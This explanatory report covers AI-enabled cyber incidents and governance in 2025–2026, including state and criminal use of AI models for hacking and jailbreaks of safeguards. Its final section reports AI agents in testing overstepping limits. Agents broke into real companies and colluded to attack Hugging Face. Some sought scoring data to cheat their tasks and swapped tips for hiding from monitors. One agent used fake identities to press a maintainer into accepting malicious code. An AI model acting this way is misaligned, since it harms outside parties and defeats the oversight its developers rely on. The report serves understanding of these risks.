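# AI-enabled cyber incidents, international AI governance and competition between states

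## What an AI-enabled cyber incident is and who responds to it

An AI-enabled cyber incident is an unauthorised intrusion into a computer system, or a serious exposure to such an intrusion, in which an AI model did a substantial part of the work. Experts had predicted such incidents for years. In November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic announced that Chinese state hackers had used its model Claude to carry out most of the steps in an espionage campaign. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* treats this case as the start of a new period. Further incidents followed in 2026, and governments began to handle them as matters of national security and diplomacy.

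Officials and experts draw opposite lessons from the same events. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing its models' ability to exploit software flaws when the models escaped the test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts freely shared AI models. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, concluded that cooperation between China and the United States was "far more necessary than confrontation", Chen, Tao and Chen reported in *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (2026), an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Sean Cairncross, then the US national cyber director, drew a different lesson from the break-in. He warned in October that direct government involvement would slow American innovation, and urged AI companies to secure their systems against China so that the United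 States keeps its lead, according to Starks (2026) in *National cyber director*.

Neither lesson follows from the break-in alone. Liu must also assume that such a failure could start in either country and do damage in the other. Cairncross must assume that a state with weaker models than its rival would be badly exposed, and that the delay caused by rules would do more harm than the accidents they prevented. A person can believe all of this at once, and some officials seem to. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Washington that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", according to TechRadar's *'New arena for strategic rivalry'*. Within weeks, he described an American proposal to China for a "notification mechanism" covering AI incidents, according to Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). Sun Chenghao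 of Tsinghua University expressed a similar mix of views in an Agence France-Presse story, Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*, saying that the two powers increasingly understand the risks in the same way but that China worries "security" may become a tool for holding back its technology.

There is also a theoretical argument for the race. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the poor record of cyberattacks as weapons of war. Russia's attacks on Ukrainian communications and energy in 2022 did limited damage, and Ukraine recovered quickly. The paper attributes this record to human limits, because a team can study only so many targets and run only so many operations at a time. If AI lifts those limits, an attacker could break systems faster than the victim restores them, and the damage would start to resemble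 that of bombing. Falling behind in AI would then leave a state with weaker weapons than its rivals. This is a projection, and the evidence so far falls well short of it. The campaign that Anthropic exposed had about 30 targets and succeeded against "a handful", and Claude made up some of the credentials it claimed to have taken.

### Four kinds of incident

The words "a substantial part of the work" leave out the hacker who merely has a chatbot polish a fraudulent email. "Serious exposure" brings in cases where AI has found a dangerous way into a system and nobody has used it yet. Incidents of both sorts fall into four kinds:

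- Hacking directed by a state. The group behind the campaign of 2025, which Anthropic labels GTG-1002 and links to the Chinese government, used Claude against technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies.
- Hacking by criminals. Sellers on underground marketplaces offer ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attacker needs, according to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the news agency AAP carried.
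- Unordered intrusions, in which an AI agent breaks into a target that its operator had not told it to attack. No human directed OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a point that China's science ministry newspaper stressed in a passage translated in ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*.
- Dangerous exposure of software flaws found by AI. A small team of programmers in California said it had used AI to build a "worm", a program that spreads by itself, which could have compromised millions of accounts on the Chinese app WeChat had the team released it.

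Each kind of incident calls for a different response because a different party is responsible. Diplomats and intelligence agencies deal with the first kind, which a foreign government is behind. The police deal with criminals. When an agent breaks in without being ordered to, the company or person running it is responsible but may have meant no harm, and in a case like the WeChat worm, the people who found the flaw may have helped everyone. A victim cannot always tell which kind of incident it faces. Hugging Face first described its attacker only as an autonomous AI agent system, which, as far as the company could tell from its own systems, could have belonged to anyone.

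No official definition covers exactly these incidents. M. S. Raunak and Peter Cihon of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed two categories in a workshop presentation, *AI Incident Management* (2026). An "AI cybersecurity incident" is an attack on an AI system, such as the theft of a model. An "AI-induced incident" is one in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system caused harm. State hacking, criminal hacking and intrusions that nobody ordered all belong in the second category, but the WeChat worm fits poorly because it harmed nobody. Only the first definition includes events that "imminently" jeopardise a system. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that the boundary between a real incident and a near miss remains unsettled.

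*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) presents an eight-step test for whether an incident needs international coordination and applies it to ten cases. The test rated the AI-assisted state espionage case "escalate". It rated a security hole that exposed the database of a platform for AI agents one level lower, "alert", because little harm had occurred although a great deal was possible. Most triggers in the European and Californian laws the paper examines require confirmed harm. If the test had required it too, it might have missed the exposed database altogether.

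### Models, agents and safeguards

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al.) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. This breadth creates a security problem because developers train these models to write and repair code, and a model that can repair a weakness in code can usually find one.

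An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by taking actions on computers, with little step-by-step direction. It runs a program, reads the result and tries something else. Zhou Hongyi, a co-founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, argued after the Hugging Face break-in that agents change the effort an attack takes as well as the skill behind it. A human hacker may give up after several hundred failures, but an agent can fail ten thousand times and needs to succeed only once. According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI's test involved around 1,200 agents.

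Safeguards are a developer's measures to stop a model from helping with harm, such as training it to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and monitoring accounts for abuse. A jailbreak is a way of presenting a request so that the model does what its safeguards should have prevented. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded around half the time when they had ten attempts, even though developers had been getting better at resisting them.

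Safeguards on AI models can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack on its systems, leading American models refused to process the material because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The company turned to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf complained, in remarks quoted in Republic World's *AI vs AI*, that defenders need near-frontier tools within hours and cannot wait for a vetted application programme. Chinese state media reported that the Chinese model had "saved the day". A Hugging Face manager did say the model helped to contain the attack quickly, but ChinaTalk concludes that it was mostly used to investigate the attack afterwards. That finding undermines most of the state media account but not Wolf's complaint.

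GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it on their own machines, and its developer can't control who uses it after that. This let Hugging Face keep sensitive data in-house, and it could also let a hacker keep their activity hidden from the developer. Anthropic caught GTG-1002 because the group used Anthropic's own service, where staff could see the activity and cut it off. They could not have seen it if the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines. IISD, summarising the 2026 safety report, also notes that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace. In late 2025 the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed models. If that gap holds, restricting a closed model gives defenders some months to repair their software, but probably not much more.

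### The agencies and what they want

In the United States the division of labour comes largely from an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The immediate cause was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that far outpaced humans at finding and exploiting new flaws, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* reports that Trump had put off signing in May for fear of impeding the American lead over China. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as a means of attack. Agencies differ in which of the two they mainly work on.

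The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, both intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. These jobs conflict whenever the agency learns of a software flaw that nobody else knows about, because its defenders want the software's maker to fix the flaw and its spies may want to use it. Under the order, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director also decides which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models", and the threshold is classified. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that an intelligence agency will judge the country's most powerful models with no duty to give Congress even an unclassified summary. Hickok concedes that secrecy stops adversaries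 from working out which attacks the government can detect. But that is a much stronger reason to hide the test questions than to hide which models reached the threshold.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure. It does no spying, so it wants flaws fixed quickly. On June 10 it issued a binding directive that changed how federal agencies decide which flaws to fix first, citing as one reason that AI is speeding up hacking.

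The order makes the Treasury responsible for a voluntary clearinghouse in which companies and agencies coordinate their searches for flaws, confirm what they find and distribute the fixes. The Treasury already looks after the financial sector's cyber preparedness. In November 2026, *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, described outages at banks, airlines and federal agencies caused by patches that engineers had installed to close flaws found by AI. The Treasury may therefore prefer slower, more careful repairs than CISA would, to keep payments running.

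Commerce both tests AI models and promotes the companies that make them. Its testing unit, part of NIST, is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI. In May 2026, under its earlier name, CAISI, the centre announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations and said that developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. It also described itself as industry's primary point of contact in government, a role that fits awkwardly with testing industry's models. An Associated Press investigation, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and reported that it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had begun to report informally to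 the White House. Commerce also licenses exports, so it may also have to decide whether to keep a chip or a model from a rival state.

The national cyber director is the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity, in a White House office that Congress created in 2021. The office writes strategy and leaves operations to CISA, according to Dark Reading's *President Trump to Nominate Former RNC Official as National Cyber Director*. Cairncross lost the post in November 2026. Jay Clayton is filling it until the Senate votes on Trump's nominee, Kirsten Davies, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. Clayton is also director of national intelligence and, since October, the White House's lead on AI, with a task force that had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped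 as White House AI czar* (2026). For now, one official oversees the agencies that spy on foreign networks and advises the president on protecting American ones. This may speed up decisions, but it is unclear whether defensive concerns will be fully considered.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, writes and enforces rules on online content, data and AI services. Chinese AI policy has so far concentrated on everyday harms, such as AI avatars made in a person's likeness without consent, but security is becoming a higher priority. In September 2026 the regulator's journal published an article in which Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed espionage and attacks on critical infrastructure among AI's main risks and called for public advisories naming foreign states that use AI to spy.

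The UK AI Security Institute, part of Britain's science and technology ministry, tests frontier models and publishes research on them. It wants early access to models and depends on developers to grant it. The Australian Signals Directorate, like the NSA, combines foreign electronic intelligence with national cyber defence, and so faces the same conflict over flaws. Unlike CAISSI and the British institute, the European Commission can enforce rules on developers. Its enforcement powers under the European Union's AI Act began on August 2, 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The Commission wants developers to comply, and it runs no spy service whose needs could conflict with that aim.

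### From intrusion to agreement

After an intrusion, these bodies face a series of decisions. Investigators first work on attribution, which means deciding who is responsible and sometimes naming them publicly. The next question is whom the victim and the AI developer must tell, and how soon. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on the views of 23 experts, finds that no security reporting standard exists for AI agents. A useful report will often reveal a software flaw, and whoever receives it has to decide whether to pass the flaw to the software's maker or keep it. Governments and developers also have to decide who may use the model used in the intrusion, and whether they can keep a rival state from obtaining it. Finally, states have to decide whether to agree on warnings to one another or on common limits.

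Events do not always follow this order. CISA cannot wait for attribution before telling agencies to install a patch, and the WeChat worm involved no intruder to identify. But the later links depend on the earlier ones. Two governments can hardly warn each other about incidents that their own companies never report. And if one warns the other about a flaw before a fix is ready, its rival can use the flaw to attack systems that are still vulnerable.

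## State and criminal hackers using AI models

Anthropic noticed the GTG-1002 campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days investigating its extent and banning accounts as it found them. Most of what outsiders know about the campaign comes from one Anthropic report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic describes the group as well funded and lists chemical manufacturers among its roughly 30 targets. The group is known to have broken into only a handful of them.

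Human operators chose the targets. Claude then looked for weaknesses, broke in and sorted through what it found. The operators stepped in at a few points, for example to approve a break-in or to decide which data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work overall.

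Anthropic cites the speed and volume of requests as evidence for that figure but gives no calculation. The share of the work done by AI is also a poor measure of how much AI added. Ordinary scanning programs, which hackers have used for decades, also do nearly all the work of scanning a network. It would be more useful to know how many people the group would have needed without Claude and whether those people would have got into more places or fewer, but Anthropic reports neither.

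Claude invented credentials and often overstated its findings or presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic regards such errors as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The group mostly used freely available security tools and wrote little software of its own beyond what connected those tools to Claude. In a later review of misuse cases, Anthropic gave the campaign its maximum risk score of 100, even though the group had used no more techniques than medium-risk attackers do. The score reflected the way an AI agent had coordinated the attack.

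Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as the addresses of the attacking machines, that other defenders could look for in their own records. It also did not set out its evidence that the group worked for China. Some researchers doubt that the campaign was as successful or as autonomous as Anthropic reported, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks*. *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* (2026), which covers a later case, notes that Beijing regularly denies conducting or condoning data theft by hacking. The basic story is still credible, since a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing misuse of its own product. The claims about autonomy deserve less confidence, because only Anthropic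 has seen the data behind them.

### The intrusions in Mexico

The next large case came to light outside the AI companies, when Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up looking online for traces of recent attacks, found long conversations between a hacker and Claude about breaking into Mexican government systems. Gambit concluded that the hacker had taken 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Mexico has about 130 million people, so the figure cannot be a count of living taxpayers. In its full technical report, published in April 2026, Gambit counted nine breached government organisations and dated the intrusions from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, according to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government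 agencies, report says*.

Claude at first warned the hacker about malicious intent and kept refusing some requests, but it eventually carried out thousands of commands on government networks. When Claude ran into problems, the hacker turned to ChatGPT. Gambit says ChatGPT supplied useful advice, while OpenAI says its tools refused to comply.

Several of the alleged victims dispute Gambit's report. According to SC Media, Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, the state of Jalisco said only federal networks were affected, and the federal tax authority also dismissed the report. Gambit also stood to gain from the publicity, since it released its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. However, Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved, which makes it hard to doubt that somebody misused Claude but does not establish how much they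 stole.

Gambit does not believe a foreign government was behind the Mexican case. If Gambit is right, the case is better evidence than GTG-1002 of what AI adds. A well-resourced espionage group might have broken into a few large organisations without AI, but it is much less clear that a hacker with no known backing could have got into nine government bodies within about two months.

### Cheaper models and old weaknesses

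Hackers can increase their attacks without using the most powerful AI models. In August 2026 TeamT5, a Taiwanese security research firm, reported that hacking groups affiliated with the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks. *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reports that the groups favour models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek because they are cheap, easy to customise and have weak safeguards. TeamT5 had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, a more powerful Chinese model, and believes hackers find it too expensive to run.

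The doubling is hard to interpret because the story gives no starting figure or method of counting, and attacks might have increased for other reasons, such as new orders from Beijing. TeamT5 also concedes that it could not always identify the model. It has better evidence, from scripts and logs it obtained, that hackers affiliated with the government used DeepSeek throughout their operations. One group used it to write exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. Another used it to collect internet addresses and map a company's websites. Most of this is routine work that a junior employee could do.

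Hackers also use American models. TeamT5 found a group using Claude inside the network of a Taiwanese technology company. Another security firm, CyCraft, found thousands of screenshots from a Chinese start-up that had used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. The start-up had about ten employees and sold hacking software for 300,000 to 500,000 yuan ($44,500 to $74,000). At least four hacking groups bought from it, and the activity of one overlaps with that of a group the US Justice Department says the Chinese government backs. Sellers like this make it harder to distinguish state hacking from crime because they can supply the same tools to state and criminal hackers.

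The same thing happened on a larger scale with ARTEX, a free program that a developer released in July 2026. It coordinates AI agents for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. It has no model of its own, so users connect one of their choice. The FBI warned on November 13 that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August, most often with DeepSeek models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. By then the developer had withdrawn it, but copies were still circulating. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, the security company Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted the program's control panel, although some may have belonged to legitimate testers.

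Microsoft says that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations from September. Most of the attempts failed. After getting into ConnectWise, which supplies software to IT service providers, the group tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of the company's customers at a rate of 2,900 attempts a minute, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft*. The security firm Huntress identified at least 162 customers that the hackers had compromised, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. A success rate of about 7% might be poor for a team that picked each target by hand, but automated attempts take so little effort that attackers can tolerate many failures. Criminals have also used ARTEX. In South Korea, police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90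 organisations, carried out mostly with the tool. The gang stole about 8.2 million records.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the NCSC found that attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and that the tools gave them no ability that ordinary hackers lacked. The attacks were, however, faster, cheaper and more persistent. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on November 30 that AI tools also appeared to have enabled an attack that disrupted online services at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits. The government has not named the attackers or the tools.

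### How good the best models are

The incidents so far mostly show what hackers can do with older or cheaper models. Officials rely on tests of the newest models to judge what may come next, and the results changed quickly during 2026. *5 Takes on Mythos*, by the blogger foxphilip, notes that at the start of the year the *International AI Safety Report* had only just moved from discussing largely hypothetical attacks to discussing real ones, such as semi-autonomous operations by state-level hackers. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release to the public.

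Two months later, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on that model in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review distinguishes finding a flaw in software from exploiting it, two skills that people often conflate. Epoch combined about fifteen sets of standard tests, mostly of exploitation, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview scored in April roughly what the trend since early 2025 had predicted for November, a lead of about seven months. The estimate is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, but even the low end is a real jump.

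The evidence on finding flaws is much harder to interpret. Epoch counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations and found that the number was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. According to TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive' for UK cyber security*, the browser maker Mozilla reported that Mythos Preview had helped it find 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, compared with 22 when it used an earlier Claude model on an earlier version. But Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and people who search much harder will find more flaws even with the same tool. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used program that programmers had already checked with several AI tools. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding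 flaws, and that the new one mainly wasted less of people's time on false alarms and trivial problems.

The clearest improvement was in exploitation, which attackers need more than defenders do. Defenders can use an exploit to confirm that a flaw is real, but they can fix the flaw without one.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) simulates something closer to a whole attack by building mock company networks, called cyber ranges, and measuring how far a model gets through them without human help. Two of these tests, in April and December 2026, show how much model performance changed over that period.

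| | The Last Ones (April) | Zero Energy (December) |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Small and weakly defended | Small, with much stronger security |
| Route in | AISI planted one, with 32 steps | AISI planted none |
| Defenders | None | Automated protection software, but nobody responding to alarms |
| Result | Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12, and GPT-6 Astra all 11 that ran to completion |

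In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, according to AISI. The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on its first try. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The two successful models also did original research, forming hypotheses and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. In an April interview described in Clarke's *Top cybersecurity chief warns of AI dangers*, the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, took comfort that the new models were "not finding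 new attacks", but by December that was much less reassuring.

### What a test network can tell an official

Zero Energy was easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' safeguards. Nobody watched the network or responded to alarms, some built-in Windows protections were off for technical reasons, and the software lacked updates issued since September. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no login credentials. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI acknowledging that this put the models roughly in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. The "12 out of 12" result therefore doesn't predict how often such a model would break into a bank.

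The lack of defenders in these tests probably matters most. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would give a good security team plenty of time to notice something odd and cut the intruder off. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade such a team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. That doesn't show that a model couldn't, though. In some of the ARTEX attacks, hackers gained privileged access in under three hours, and the FBI warned that defenders had little time to react even when the attack set off alerts. Tests against human defenders would help to settle this. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding them, partly because models may soon beat every range that lacks active defenders.

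Haigh also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Many organisations have no security team working overnight, so the test's lack of defenders is realistic for them. But Zero Energy had no cloud services, which most organisations now use, and no real users or forgotten old equipment. It is hard to say whether these would make a network easier or harder for a model to attack.

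Results also depend heavily on the test. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on challenges involving real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones, 39% on hard ones and 0% on "Elite" ones. The model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are at best a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for an AI. GPT-6 Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 14% of the easy challenges and 17% of the hard ones. Comparisons between models on the same test are generally more trustworthy than any single score.

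These tests can understate or overstate what models can do. AISI says its December results show only the models' minimum capabilities, since a bigger budget or human guidance might produce better results. But AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a high score does not always mean that a model did the task as intended.

The cost figure may be the most useful result for an official. If only one attempt in a hundred worked against a real, defended organisation, each success would still cost about $17,000 at $168 an attempt. That is less than half of what the Chinese start-up charged for its cheapest hacking software. The one-in-a-hundred rate is invented, and the calculation leaves out the risk that failed attempts will alert the victim. Even so, the price of running the model is unlikely to deter a state or a competent criminal gang.

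Getting hold of the model is harder, because OpenAI's public versions have safeguards that AISI's test versions lacked, and the company can ban users it catches. Hackers can avoid both obstacles by using open-weight models. AISI found that two leading ones from 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It cautioned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps in ability. After the December test, AISI said that open-weight models comparable to the Astra models might appear in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

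### Whether defenders gain more

Anthropic justifies continuing to build such models by arguing that the abilities that help attackers are also crucial for defence. The argument suits a company that sells these models, but there is a good case for it. A software maker has its own product's source code and can attack the product as often as it likes before release, without fear of getting caught. Once it fixes a flaw, no attacker can use that flaw against an updated system. And if a program contains a limited number of serious flaws, cheap searching should eventually find most of them. The curl result is consistent with this. Epoch took it as a sign that Mythos Preview was not much better than earlier tools at finding flaws, but it may also mean that those tools had left few to find.

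Defenders have also reported practical results. The security company Palo Alto Networks told Epoch's readers that frontier models did the equivalent of a year of its penetration testing in less than three weeks. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that British government pilot projects used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in public systems. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". Horne was more guarded, saying that tools like Mythos Preview could be a net benefit if they had proper safeguards.

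Holley's argument works best for organisations like Mozilla, which has skilled engineers and can send a fix to its users quickly. The ARTEX attackers did particularly well against neglected systems, such as supplier portals, staff apps and old services. Many of their victims needed somebody to install an update or switch off an old machine, and a better bug-finding model does neither by itself. Haigh now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours and to take systems offline if they can't update them, which would be hard for a small hospital or a water utility.

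AI therefore probably favours defenders of well-maintained software in the long run, but in the meantime attackers have the advantage against neglected systems. How long that lasts depends on whether ordinary organisations can speed up their repairs before hackers can download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be possible within a year if AISI's estimate is right.

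## Break-ins by AI agents that nobody ordered

During 2026, four AI developers and a British government institute learned that AI agents being tested or trained had targeted outsiders without anyone telling them to. Several of these intrusions went unnoticed for months, so the public did not learn of them in the order they happened.

### Tests that reached real companies

The earliest known case dates from January 2026, when an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was taking a hacking test. It had to retrieve hidden data from a made-up target. Anthropic reported in September that the model could not abort the task and broke into the systems of real third parties.

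Three other Claude models did similar things in later tests. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the made-up target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model got into accounts unrelated to the test, then stopped after identifying them as real. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the code, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Automated scanners removed the code after about an hour, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a list of such accidents.

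Anthropic noticed none of this at the time. It searched about 141,000 test records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and announced three incidents on July 30. That search missed the January case, which staff found in August while gathering records for an outside reviewer.

Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during tests by a contractor, Irregular, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). The tests should have had no internet connection. Google informed the companies but told the public only in September, after the Wall Street Journal learned of the break-ins. Google says it saw no need to tell the public because Gemini did no damage and stopped each time it found that a company was real.

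But a model stopping an attack once is weak evidence of restraint. When Anthropic replayed parts of its research model's test, the model continued the attack in most replays.

Meta confirmed on August 5 that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had hacked another company during one of Irregular's tests. The model made changes to the victim's internal systems, according to Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, which relies on a report by The Information. Irregular told all the affected developers about the problem in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

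### OpenAI's agents on a German wiki

DseWiki is a largely dormant German-language programming site that anyone can edit. AI agents began posting there on May 24 and eventually made more than 15,000 edits. They traded tips for cheating on their tasks and hiding from human monitors, according to Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. When a moderator began deleting the pages, the agents made backup copies. The Nightingale collective, a group of outside researchers, came across the edits in late August and connected them to OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed the case only after Reuters published the story on September 4.

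It is unclear when OpenAI first knew. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode some weeks earlier. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the edits stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI had looked at the site, which led the researchers to infer that employees had seen the posts and shut the agents down. If the researchers are right, someone at OpenAI knew even earlier, before the Hugging Face break-in, since Willison dates the last edits to July 2.

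The harm was small, mostly clutter on a neglected site and a volunteer's lost time. Much of what the agents did was arguably not a break-in, because anyone may edit the wiki. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London says the agents attempted hacking when they tried to tamper with the site itself, which OpenAI disputes. The case is still important because these agents seem to have been doing web research. Nobody had asked them to hack anything, so OpenAI can't attribute their conduct to the nature of the test.

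Searches for similar activity soon found more cases. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that OpenAI agents had edited its wikis and had tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool it hosts. By October 1, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. OpenAI says the Hugging Face case remains the most severe it has identified.

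### The attack on Hugging Face

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour in the July attack. Their review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that the roughly 1,200 agents involved were exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

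OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents tasks with no solution. Those agents looked for a way to cheat instead, and sought data held by Hugging Face that might show how the automated scoring worked. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help the other agents.

OpenAI says that between July 11 and 13 the agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's AI-assisted monitoring caught the intrusion. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on July 20, after an alarm about their behaviour inside its own network.

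OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On June 27 an alarm led staff to agents that were passing messages during a hacking test, and the team on duty let the test continue. On July 5 staff found that agents had taken over an internal system. They took the system offline, made some repairs and restarted the tests two days later. By July 8 agents had reached the internet again. OpenAI concedes that some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response. The signs also make it harder to describe the attack as a complete surprise, because staff had seen part of the problem and judged it tolerable.

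### The British institute's own incident

AISI had its own incident from July 25 to 28, when an agent in a hacking test tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent created several fake online identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. It finds no evidence of real-world harm, but says some attempts came close to succeeding.

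Unlike Irregular, AISI had provided internet access on purpose. Some runs contained an error that made the task look impossible without going beyond its limits, but agents overstepped in other runs too. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. That is a high rate, but the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

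### Accident or inadequate control

In all these cases, the agents were pursuing tasks their operators had set. They had a real internet connection, whether by permission, by mistake or by breaking out, and they carried on when the task led them into other people's systems.

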